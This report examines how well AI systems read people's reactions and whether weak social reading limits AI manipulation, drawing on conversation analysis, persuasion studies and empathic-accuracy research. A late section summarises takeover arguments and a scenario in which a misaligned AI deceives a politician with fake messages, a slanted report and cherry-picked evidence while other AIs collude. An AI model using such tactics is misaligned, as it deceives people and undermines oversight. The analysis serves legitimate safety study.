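# How well AI systems read people's reactions in conversation, and what that means for manipulation

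## What it takes to read a reaction, and why it could matter for manipulation

Reading a reaction means working out, during a conversation, how another person is taking what one has just said. People do this from small signs, such as a pause or a change of tone, and adjust what they say next. Linguists and psychologists have studied this skill in people for decades. Interest in whether AI systems have it is newer and comes partly from a worry about manipulation, because a chatbot that could tell how people were reacting might steer them much further than one that could not.

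A phone call to a community mediation service shows someone reading a reaction and adjusting to it. The psychologist Elizabeth Stokoe (2026) reproduces the call, from a collection of several hundred, in *Narratives in the Wild*. The mediator tells a caller who has a dispute with a neighbour that the service writes to the neighbour, visits each side separately and eventually gets everyone round a table. The caller answers most of this with "yeh" or "yes", but says "mm" when the mediator mentions the table. The mediator asks whether mediation sounds helpful. After 0.7 seconds of silence, the caller says that it might be, but that she is not too sure about seeing "this girl" at all. The mediator then says "you'd be willin' t'see two of our mediators", just to talk about it, rather than repeating the explanation or defending the meeting. The caller says "Oh of course" before the mediator has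 finished, and moments later the mediator asks when would be a good time to visit.

The "mm", the silence and the hedge are cues, observable signs of a person's reaction. The caller is the target, the person a speaker is trying to influence. In some experiments the target is a computer program. The mediator went through five steps in those few seconds.

1. Notice the cue. This is harder than it sounds, since one of the cues is a single syllable and another is the absence of any. It helps that unwelcome answers have a recognisable shape. *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response*, a study of several languages, describes how people tend to accept an offer right away but delay a refusal, often putting an in-breath, an "uhm", a hedge or a "well" in front of it. A listener who knows the pattern can hear a refusal coming.

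2. Infer the state behind the cue. A silence can mean reluctance, but it can also mean that the other person is thinking or has turned to look at the door. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, quote a man who asks on the phone whether someone will be in the office on Monday. He hears nothing for about two seconds and answers his own question: "Probably not." The mediator had more to go on, because the caller's words pointed to the neighbour as the obstacle and left mediation itself open. Psychologists call the general ability theory of mind: understanding behaviour in terms of what others believe, want and feel.

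3. Predict what each possible reply would do. The mediator could have stressed that the meeting was a long way off, or argued for it, or let the caller go. Choosing well among these takes some idea of how this caller would respond to each. The name for this is planning theory of mind, which means using an understanding of someone's beliefs and wants to work out what to say or do to change them. It is a separate skill from inference. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) pulls the two apart with a persuasion game that has two versions. In one, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, so only prediction is left to do. In the other, the persuader has to find those things out by talking.

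4. Choose the reply and time it. In another of Stokoe's calls, a mediator mentions that the service would also hear the neighbour's point of view, and the caller goes silent for a full second. The mediator picks up on it and says that the neighbour can always say no. The caller promptly asks whether there is anyone else to call, because this isn't going to work. So the mediator reacted to the silence and still lost the client, by handing over a reason to refuse. Timing matters too. A good reply that comes late has to undo a refusal that the other person has already spoken aloud.

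5. Learn from the result. "Oh of course" told the first mediator that the guess was right. She could act on that at once, by fixing a date, and could also use the same wording on the next reluctant caller. Stokoe built a training method around this kind of feedback. She plays mediators a recorded call, stops it at a difficult moment, has them work out what they would say next, and then plays what actually happened.

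Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, use a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which an emotion has to show in the speaker's voice, and the listener has to perceive it and then use it. They point out that a failure at any of these steps can look the same from outside. If an assistant gives a frustrated caller exactly the answer it would give a calm one, it may have missed the frustration, or it may have registered it and sensibly stuck to the question. Since the answer alone doesn't show which happened, a test of social reading has to check perception separately from behaviour.

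### Persuasion, manipulation and the space between them

Most people would say the mediator didn't manipulate the caller, because the aim was open, the request was small and the caller could still back out. But Stokoe points out that the sentence that worked was a statement about what kind of person the caller is. It was hardly an argument for mediation. Callers often describe the neighbour as someone who would never cooperate, which implies that they themselves would, so it is awkward for them to then say no.

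Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can judge. The two overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use persuasion as an umbrella term for both rational persuasion and manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reserves the word "persuasion" for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, and regards manipulation as something quite different. The broad sense is more convenient for interpreting experiments. Real conversations also tend to mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example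 of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most proposed definitions into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Many writers stress secrecy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for instance, contrasts open advocacy with the pursuit of a goal that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, such as selling an upgrade while appearing only to help. Secrecy of this kind is part of much of what people fear from chatbots, but people also commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are hard for the target to miss.

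How much manipulation depends on social skill varies a lot with the tactic. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried giving her reasons without success, and ten other tactics remain. He can nag her or exaggerate the advantages of his plan without knowing much about her. But he has to know what she fears to exploit it, and what she feels responsible for to make her feel guilty. If he tries guilt, it would also help to see whether it was turning into annoyance.

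Tailoring, or personalisation, means fitting a message to what the speaker knows or infers about one target. It can be done in advance, from a profile that lists someone's age and politics, without noticing any cues. It can also be done live, as it was on the mediator's call. El-Sayed and colleagues say conversational AI poses a different risk from earlier media partly because it can change its strategy according to what the user has just said, which a poster advertisement can't do.

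Most experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense. Researchers typically ask people for their view on a scale from 0 to 100, let them talk with a chatbot, ask again, and compare the answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation. This measures how far opinion moved, but not whether good reasons, flattery or an invented statistic moved it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. Although the paper is about manipulation, it calls the change "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative messages may both have contributed to it. Much of the evidence on AI persuasion therefore bears on manipulation only indirectly.

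### How a language model learns, and which cues reach it

A language model learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. During training, it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the next prediction slightly better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models trained in this general way come to represent patterns that nobody coded by hand. Novels, advice columns, interviews and forum quarrels contain a great many patterns about people. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, often using people's ratings of its answers or a measured outcome, such as whether a piece of code ran or, in principle, whether a reader changed their mind.

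Most chatbots do not change their weights during a conversation. They can still respond to a rebuff, because the model processes the earlier messages again before each reply. But the rebuff won't affect the next conversation unless the developer stores it or trains on it later. The mediator did the fifth step on the job, but for a chatbot much of that step depends on what the developer collects and rewards.

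The other four steps depend first on which signals reach the system. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) separates the words of an utterance from everything the voice adds, such as pitch, tone, accent and emotional state. How someone speaks the words is usually called delivery. Words and delivery can conflict, as when a person in obvious distress says that everything is fine. The table shows which signals each channel carries.

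| Cue | Typed chat | Speech turned into a transcript | Speech taken in directly | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words, hedges, short replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a pause | Only if the software adds times | Usually lost | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch, pace, a shaking voice | No | Usually lost | Yes | Yes |
| Face, gaze, gesture | No | No | No | Yes |

A language model is idle between messages in a typed chat. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that when a new message arrives, the model can estimate how much time has passed only from the amount of text or from explicit mentions of time. Developers can supply a clock, and *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) studies AI agents that can look up the current time when a message carries no date. A clock helps the model detect a gap of a week, but it does little to reveal a hesitation of 0.7 seconds,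 which would be lost in the time spent typing anyway. The model also receives only the finished message, without any openings the writer tried and deleted.

Text can sometimes convey how something was said. Stokoe's transcripts mark silences to a tenth of a second, along with breaths, stretched sounds and overlapping talk, and a text-only model could be given one of them to work from. Ordinary speech recognition produces nothing so detailed, but many voice assistants rely on it. They turn speech into a transcript, work out a reply in text and read the reply aloud. Bartelds and colleagues observe that such a system cannot act on the caller's voice, because the audio is no longer available when the system makes its decisions. A realtime voice system takes in speech and answers in speech during a live exchange, with no transcript in between, so it receives a sigh, though it may not use it. Video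 adds the face, hands and gaze. Levinson and Torreira discuss gaze among the signals that may help people judge when a speaker is about to finish.

### The limiting argument

With these pieces in place, it is possible to set out the claim that weak social reading protects people from manipulation by AI.

1. Strong manipulation requires all five steps: noticing the cue, inferring the state behind it, predicting the effect of each possible reply, choosing and timing the reply, and learning from the result.
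2. AI systems are weak at some of these steps.
3. So there is a limit to how strongly AI systems can manipulate people.

The word "strong" is important to this argument, which is most plausible when a manipulator wants a particular person to do something that is bad for them and that they would normally resist. It is less plausible for shifting the average opinion of a large group by a few points. A resistant person has objections, often unspoken, and a manipulator who misses them will keep pushing in the wrong place. Mistakes may also set a manipulator back more than someone who argues honestly, because a clumsy guilt trip can show the target what is going on, while a poor argument merely fails to convince. However, even weak influence can do a lot of damage if it reaches millions of people.

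Both premises can be disputed. Against the claim that strong manipulation needs all five steps, one could cite Irving's cruder tactics, or a persuader who succeeds just by presenting a lot of information. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that the ability to persuade doesn't require the ability to reason about a target's mind, though how far this applies to manipulation is disputed.

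The claim that AI systems are weak at some steps could be false, or true only for now. It also covers different kinds of weakness. A text chatbot misses a sigh because it receives no sound, which a microphone and a different model might fix. If a voice system receives the sigh but doesn't adjust its response, better hardware won't help. Whether a system counts as weak also depends on the comparison. A model could read people much less well than an experienced mediator does and still do about as well as the average stranger on the phone.

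## Arguments over whether weak social skills limit manipulation

Any protection from AI systems' weak social reading will last only as long as the weakness does. AI systems have overtaken people at many things that once looked hard, so anyone who expects them to stay worse at reading people needs a reason. The most concrete reason is that models get very little practice at it.

### Practice at influencing people

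During training, a language model reads about an enormous number of quarrels, courtships and sales pitches without taking part in any, and sceptics think this leaves an important gap. Text can teach a model what people believe and want, and what they are likely to do next, but planning theory of mind also requires it to know what effect its own words would have. A novel might show a man forgiving his brother after an apology, but readers can't find out whether he would have forgiven him without it. The mediators in Stokoe's recordings can try the same sentence on many reluctant callers and hear how each one responds.

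A developer could give a model the same chance to practise by hiring many people to talk with it, but that would be expensive. The model could practise more cheaply on other AI systems, but it would then learn what influences AI systems rather than people. If neither approach works, even very advanced models could still have poor social skills because no one had paid for the practice they needed.

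One reply is that general intelligence might make up for missing practice. Reading is also closer to practice than it seems, because plenty of text records what someone tried and how it turned out. Psychologists publish randomised experiments on persuasion, and people write posts about what made them leave a church or a marriage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions that a system with strong AI research skills might use them to build the social skills it lacks. None of this helps much with timing or tone of voice, which text seldom records.

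Developers may also have useful data already. People often ask chatbots about politics and say which way they lean, and a few of those chats end with something like "you convinced me". With enough of these chats, a developer could compare how quickly different models persuade people. The sample would be unrepresentative, though, because people who invite a chatbot to change their mind aren't very resistant, and those who find it unconvincing may just close the window. Leaving aside whether it should, a company could get better evidence by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and comparing what they go on to say or buy. This would also be practice on real people, at a scale no mediator could match.

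The best-supported reply is that superior knowledge can substitute for social skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems out-persuaded expert humans across 18,978 conversations. If they can do that with little practice, practice isn't necessary for persuasion in general. It might still be necessary for strong manipulation, since more facts probably won't get a wary pensioner to hand over their savings.

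The practice argument explains well why a model might be socially clumsy today, but it gives little reason to expect the clumsiness to last. The main obstacle to improvement is cost, and a single developer could decide to pay it if it found persuasion profitable enough.

### Scoring persuasion

Some sceptics argue that developers can't train persuasion at all, because it is too hard to measure, and that training on more text won't produce it as a by-product. Post-training works well on code because a computer can run programs and check whether they pass their tests, thousands of times an hour. There is no comparable test for whether someone has changed their mind. Somebody has to ask the person, who may just be polite, may have changed their mind for some other reason, or may soon change it back. A chat of twenty messages also produces only one result, with little to show which message was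 responsible. Likes and shares are easy to count, but they measure attention.

*my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a forum post, predicts that any strict benchmark of superhuman persuasion would be "rapidly Goodharted out of existence". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. For example, a model that learns to win debates in front of a judge may mostly have learned what that judge likes.

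Noisy measurement is a good reason to distrust a claim that some model has reached superhuman persuasion, but a weaker reason to think that training models to persuade can't work, because a noisy score is still usable with enough data. Suppose that the shift in people's opinions varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that a new version of a chatbot moves people 2 points further on average than the old one. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a developer would need about 1,600 conversations with each version to notice the improvement. Repeating that for hundreds of small improvements would be slow and expensive but feasible, and researchers have already trained models on measured persuasion.

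Others reply that a model could be more persuasive than the best human without outscoring that person on social skills, because it could combine the strengths of many people. Every gifted salesperson, preacher or politician fails to persuade some people, but most people are susceptible to someone. A model that had learned to imitate all of these persuaders, and chose the right one to imitate for each target, would be more persuasive than any of them without any new techniques.

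This reply assumes that the model can tell which voice will work on each person, which is the very ability in dispute. Suppose there are ten persuaders, each of whom can win over a different tenth of the population. A model that could imitate all ten would persuade everyone if it always chose the right voice for each person, but if it chose at random it would persuade only a tenth, no more than any one of the ten persuaders. A chatbot could get around this by trying the voices one after another. It would then only have to notice when one was working, as long as the first few failures hadn't put the person off.

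### What a conversation can carry

A third group of arguments would apply even to a system with unlimited practice and a perfect score, because great intelligence doesn't remove limits on the information a system receives or what it can do in response. A superb chess program that starts with half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player. A persuader in a chat window gets perhaps a few hundred words from the target and can send only words back. Human persuaders can often offer more, such as money, friendship, status or a test drive.

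The shortage of incoming information is a real limit. The caller in Stokoe's recording who didn't want to see "this girl" may have been thinking of an incident she never mentioned, and no listener, however clever, could have worked that out from an "mm". But in a conversation, unlike with a fixed set of data, the persuader can ask for more. "What happened last time you spoke to her?" might reveal more than hours of analysis. People also tell chatbots a lot without much prompting, and a system with a memory can accumulate what they say over months.

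Another worry is that behaviour may be chaotic, so that tiny unknown differences grow until prediction fails. Someone's answer can depend on whether they slept badly or argued with their boss. This is a strong objection to long scripted plans, in which the tenth sentence works only if the person responded to the previous nine exactly as expected. The objection is weak against a persuader who adjusts along the way, but that persuader has to notice how the person reacted to the last remark. So if people really are hard to predict, reading their reactions becomes more valuable, and a system that reads them badly is at a greater disadvantage.

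Simulating a whole brain to find the perfect words may also be computationally infeasible. Even a crude model that treats each neuron as a switch has far too many possible states to search. That would rule out an AI finding ten words that make anyone do anything. But it matters little for ordinary manipulation, because human manipulators don't simulate brains either. The mediator needed only a rough idea that the caller was willing to talk but didn't want to meet the neighbour.

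Some sceptics argue that persuasion has a low ceiling for anyone, however intelligent. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, because two competent players always draw, while chess has a very high one. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses, because people are unpredictable and resist being pushed. Evolution has also presumably selected humans for persuasion over a long time, which it never did for advanced mathematics, so the best human persuaders may already be near the ceiling. On this view, good salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. That may well be true, but it offers limited reassurance about AI, because software can do both easily.

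### The complexity of choosing what to say

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives the computational argument a precise form. The paper deals with one kind of persuasion, which is choosing which facts to reveal. It uses four ingredients:

- a set of possible states of the world, with a probability for each;
- a claim E that the persuader wants the listener to believe;
- a list of facts, each of which rules out some of the possible states;
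- a threshold p, the degree of belief that counts as success.

The question is whether the persuader can reveal some selection R from the list that raises the listener's belief in E to at least the threshold p, so that π(E | R) ≥ p. The listener updates correctly on whatever the persuader reveals, and the persuader never has to lie.

This is difficult because the effect of one fact can depend on which others the listener knows. A buyer who hears that a used car's engine was replaced will probably trust the car less. If the buyer also hears that the manufacturer replaced the engine in every car of that model as a precaution, the replacement may become a selling point. A persuader therefore can't just rank the facts individually and reveal the best. With 30 facts, the persuader has more than a billion possible selections to choose from.

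Wojtowicz's main result is that the problem is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but a fast method of finding one in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Wojtowicz uses this difference in difficulty between finding and checking to explain why law and public relations employ so many clever people, and why audiences accept a ready-made story when they could in principle have put one together from public information.

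The printed proof contains a mistake. It is meant to show that a fast method for persuasion would also solve the exact cover problem, in which the chosen sets must together contain every item exactly once. One step treats "no item is in all of the chosen sets" as if it meant "no two of the sets overlap". The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no item common to all three, yet each pair overlaps. The theorem still holds, because it can be proved using set cover, a standard NP-complete problem, instead. In that proof, each fact rules out several states that count against the claim and one that counts in its favour, and there is one more unfavourable state that no fact can rule out. The persuader then has to eliminate the other unfavourable states using as few facts as possible, which is the set cover problem.

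Wojtowicz adds that the computation needed to find a persuasive selection can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of facts. Claims of this kind need a small adjustment after results from late 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true together, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and an older hypothesis, which allows for growth just short of exponential, remains plausible. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with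 fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so the new algorithms don't make any problem a persuader might face easier.

This may not limit AI persuaders, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the general point that a heuristic or an approximation may still work in a particular case, or that someone may find a way to avoid the problem altogether. Wojtowicz gives an easy case in which each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader wants the average to look high. The persuader then only has to reveal the highest measurements. Conversations are also short. Few people will sit through 30 facts, and even 30 facts allow only about a billion selections, which a computer can check far more easily than a person can.

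The limit also applies to human persuaders, who search far more slowly than computers. If persuasion has always been difficult because good selections are hard to find, cheap computing should make it easier. On this reading, the theorem gives more reason for concern about AI persuasion than for reassurance.

The model's most important assumption for social reading is that the persuader already has an estimate of how the listener's beliefs would respond to any selection of facts, so the only difficulty is searching for which facts to present. In a real conversation, the persuader lacks that estimate and has to form it from what the listener says and how they react, and faster search doesn't help if the estimate is wrong.

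### What an accurate reading is worth

How much a wrong picture costs depends on the alternatives, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are two types of target, and a persuader has a message fitted to each. A message fitted to the right type succeeds 60% of the time, and one fitted to the wrong type succeeds 20% of the time. There is also a general message, fitted to nobody in particular, which succeeds 45% of the time. Let q be the share of targets whose type the persuader identifies correctly. Tailoring then succeeds at a rate of

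0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q.

This is higher than 0.45 only if q is above 0.625, so a persuader who reads fewer than 62.5% of targets correctly does better by giving everyone the general message.

| Reading accuracy (q) | Success with tailoring | Compared with a general message at 45% | Compared with a general message at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5 points worse | 20 points worse |
| 62.5% | 45% | Equal | 15 points worse |
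| 80% | 52% | 7 points better | 8 points worse |
| 100% | 60% | 15 points better | Equal |

The last column shows what happens if the general message improves to 60%, perhaps because the persuader knows more or argues better. Reading people then gives no advantage, since even a perfect reader only matches the general message. A persuader in this position could be socially inept without being any less persuasive.

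The threshold also depends on how much harm a bad guess does. If a message fitted to the wrong type still succeeded 40% of the time, tailoring would beat the 45% message at any accuracy above 25%. A persuader whose accuracy is below the threshold can also gain from tailoring if it can tell which readings to trust. Under the original assumptions, a persuader with an overall accuracy of 60%, just below the threshold, succeeds 44% of the time if it tailors for everyone. If it can tell that it is right about 70% of one half of its targets and 50% of the other, it can tailor for the first half and give the second half the general message, which raises its success rate to 46.5%.

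These numbers suit ordinary persuasion, where a decent general message exists. Manipulating someone into something they would normally resist may work quite differently. Suppose the general message works on 2% of people, the wrong tailored message on 1% and the right one on 30%. Tailoring then does better than the general message once accuracy passes about 3.5%, and success depends almost entirely on how accurately the system reads people, rising from 15.5% at 50% accuracy to about 27% at 90%. If strong manipulation is like this, poor reading does limit it, even though the same weakness would barely affect the results of an experiment on political opinions.

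### The case that a small advantage is enough

Bostrom's *Superintelligence 8* is a common starting point for the opposite view, that social skill could be one of an advanced AI's most dangerous abilities. It lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, alongside abilities such as hacking and strategy. Skill at manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

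The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. This criticism counts against inferring irresistible persuasion from intelligence alone. It has less force against the claim that a system might persuade people somewhat better than other people do, which is all that some later arguments require.

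Those arguments start from the fact that a few people have gained enormous power with only human abilities. An AI with similar abilities could support many ambitious people at once and drop those who were getting nowhere. It might not need to be particularly clever. If a few capable people grew attached to a likeable system, they could help it by introducing it to a politician or discrediting its critics. Sceptics answer that famous leaders were mostly the right person at the right moment, that hardly any of them rose to power twice, and that societies push back against anyone who gets too powerful. Backing many people partly answers the point about luck, since only one of them needs to be lucky, but it doesn't address the pushback.

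Small advantages can also build up. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay replying to the idea that computational limits will keep AI weak, lists "nonlinear returns to small intelligence advantages" among what critics overlook. In another invented case, a persuader has a 55% chance of winning each contest against a rival. Over 101 independent contests, it comes out ahead about 84% of the time. Real contests may not be independent, because people talk to one another and a trick that works at first may soon become common knowledge.

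*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives social skill the least weight. Its author thinks it is a mistake to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. In the post's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The AI has given excellent advice for months, and ignoring it once led to $40 million in emergency repairs. It now raises a concern about the adviser, which a think tank report and messages from constituents appear to support. The AI helped write the report, and some of the messages are fake. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. It never has to read the politician's reactions. The post lists eight influences on what people believe, including the source's track record and the opinions of other people nearby, and only two of the eight mention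 what the AI knows about the particular person.

The post acknowledges that its scenario depends on some pessimistic assumptions: the AI is trying hard to spread a specific falsehood, other AI systems collude with it, and nobody has taken precautions. The post concludes that such a system could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

A natural objection is that this story is more about deference than persuasion. The politician gives in because the AI is usually right, much as officials rely on technical experts who may exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Officials cope with that partly by asking a second expert, but a second opinion helps little if it comes from another copy of the same model or from a system colluding with it. The post therefore recommends setting up AI systems with conflicting goals so they can catch one another's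 lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate across a government.

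## How well people read one another

Calling an AI system weak at reading people implies a comparison with humans, who are very good at some parts of the skill and poor at others. Adults time their replies to within a fraction of a second, usually without noticing. But when two strangers talk, each gets most of the other's unspoken thoughts wrong.

### Taking turns

In conversation, the gap between one person stopping and the next starting is typically about 200 milliseconds. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* points out that this is about as fast as people can respond to any signal, even one they expect. But in picture-description experiments whose results Levinson and Torreira collect, people need about 600 milliseconds to start saying a single word and about 1,500 to start a simple sentence. In the phone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, an average stretch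 of speech lasted less than 1,700 milliseconds. So listeners must predict how a sentence will finish and prepare a reply while still listening.

People usually reply sooner than they could if they waited for silence, even with an answer ready. It takes about 200 milliseconds to tell that the other person has stopped, because ordinary consonants can contain silences nearly that long. Choosing between two prepared answers takes about 350 milliseconds more, for a total of about 550. In the recordings, between 70% and 82% of replies begin within 500 milliseconds.

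In a quiz experiment, players heard a question about James Bond with the clue "007" either early in the sentence or at the very end. Brain recordings showed signs that they started planning their answer within half a second of the clue, even if the question still had a second to run. Listeners rely heavily on the words to judge when a turn will end. When researchers removed the pitch from recorded Dutch speech, people could still press a button in time with the end of each turn, but they did worse when the researchers masked the words and kept the melody. Listeners also use intonation. In a later experiment, they pressed too early if a word spoken as though it ended a sentence had been spliced into the middle of one.

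In the best-known cross-language comparison, the linguist Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers the fastest at 7 and Danish speakers the slowest at 469. In every language, people were quicker to confirm something than to deny it, and quicker when the questioner was looking at them. *Human turn-taking development* reviews more recent work on 24 languages, which found a shorter average of 59 milliseconds.

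*Expanded transition spaces* describes one exception, conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, where the average gap between question and answer was 750 milliseconds. In English, a gap of 700 milliseconds or more often comes before an unwelcome answer, and Stokoe's caller paused for about that long before saying she wasn't too sure. Among Garrwa speakers, that pause would have been unremarkable. A person or machine can measure a pause perfectly and still misread it without knowing what is normal for the speaker.

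### Signals from the listener

People seldom talk at the same time for long. Levinson and Torreira found that both speakers were talking during 3.8% of 38 hours of American phone calls. They examined 200 of these overlaps and found that 73% involved a short response such as "yeah" or "mm hm", which linguists call a backchannel. Backchannels let the listener show attention or agreement without taking a turn.

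The psychologist Herbert Clark argued that speakers treat these signals as evidence of understanding. In his account, both people keep going until they have reason to think the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a process he calls grounding. A nod may be enough for a casual remark, but someone dictating a phone number will probably want to hear it repeated. If the speaker doesn't get the evidence they need, they can slow down, rephrase or ask.

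Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, tested how much it helps speakers to monitor their listeners. One person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the instructor couldn't see the builder's workspace, and they made many more errors when the builder had only recorded instructions. Builders who were in view would hold up a block, or hover it over a spot, and wait. Instructors often responded by changing what they were saying mid-sentence. They noticed the cue, worked out what it meant and adjusted within a second or two.

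Giving feedback may take up some of the listener's attention. In the small experiment reported in *Feedback matters*, listeners judged a speaker's sadness more accurately when they couldn't give feedback, but there was no clear difference for happiness. The listeners who seem most responsive may therefore not be the ones who read the speaker best.

### Guessing what someone is thinking

Researchers usually measure how well people infer one another's thoughts and feelings with a method developed by the psychologist William Ickes. It compares an observer's account of what a person thought or felt with that person's own report. Empathic accuracy is how closely the two match.

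In the original version of this method, two people talk while a camera records them. They then watch the recording in separate rooms. Each stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes that down. Each then watches the recording again, paused at the moments the other person chose, and guesses what the other wrote. Independent raters score how well the guesses match. Researchers can also show the recording to people who weren't part of the conversation.

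The scoring gives partial credit. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, give the example of a student who had written "BORED!" An observer who guessed that the student was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable got two points. The guess "Calm, just listening" got one, and a guess that the student was fairly interested got none. A score of 20% could therefore come from reading one thought in five correctly or from a larger number of half-right guesses.

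In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes gave rounded averages of 20% for strangers, 30% for close friends, and about the same or slightly more for married couples. People who rely only on the general theme of the conversation and on stereotypes get about 5%, and hardly anyone scores much above 60%. Men did worse than Ickes's figure for couples in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, averaging about 20% when inferring their partner's thoughts. Friends seem to owe their advantage mostly to what they already know about each other's lives. For example, someone who hears a friend mention "last summer" may already know what happened then, which a stranger would not.

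Hall and Schmid Mast also tested which cues people use by showing observers short clips of students arguing about which films had been most influential. Some observers got only part of the recording. The table shows the results for the 72 observers who received the usual instruction to infer both thoughts and feelings.

| What the observer received | Average score out of 32 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
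| Video with sound | 9.06 | 28% |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28% |
| Written transcript | 6.12 | 19% |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 13% |

As a check, the researchers shuffled some observers' guesses so they no longer matched the right moments. The shuffled guesses scored 1.89, or about 6%, low enough to show that people picked up something even from the silent video. Adding the picture to the sound made almost no difference, but hearing the voice was clearly better than reading the words. Observers with only a transcript still scored about two-thirds as high as those with video, sound and words, so a system that receives only text loses less of this ability to read people than one might expect.

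Performance can be far worse. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) had 326 white American students watch interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East and guess what the men were thinking. The average score was 9%. Students scored higher if their guesses stayed closer to what the men were saying, or if their guesses fitted common stereotypes. The researchers hadn't expected the second result, and suggest that the students' stereotypes were probably milder and more accurate than they had assumed. Accurate general knowledge about a group can partly replace knowledge of the individual.

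People appear much more accurate under a different method, in which an observer watches someone tell an emotional story and continuously rates how the speaker feels. Researchers then correlate these ratings with the speaker's own. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the strength of an emotion this way. For sad stories, the average correlation was 0.91 with non-autistic speakers and 0.86 with autistic ones. A correlation can't be compared directly with one of Ickes's percentages, but following the rise and fall of a feeling that someone is describing aloud is easier than naming an unspoken thought. The two may also be separate skills. In *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) mention a study that gave the same people both kinds of test and found no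 correlation between the scores.

People can also track feelings to some extent through text messages. In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* (Steinebach, Stein and Schnell, 2025), 51 couples judged each other's mood while messaging. Their judgments followed the partner's actual mood, but they also tended to assume that their partner felt as they did.

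Effort also affects accuracy. Ickes told Bye that men who were at first less accurate than women caught up when researchers paid them for correct answers, and that feedback during a single session raised accuracy in reading a particular person by about 10%. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* cites evidence that partners become less accurate when an accurate reading would threaten their relationship, possibly because they prefer not to know.

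### Lies and first impressions

Lie detection gives a simpler test, because each answer is right or wrong. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people with no training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that police officers and judges do no better than students.

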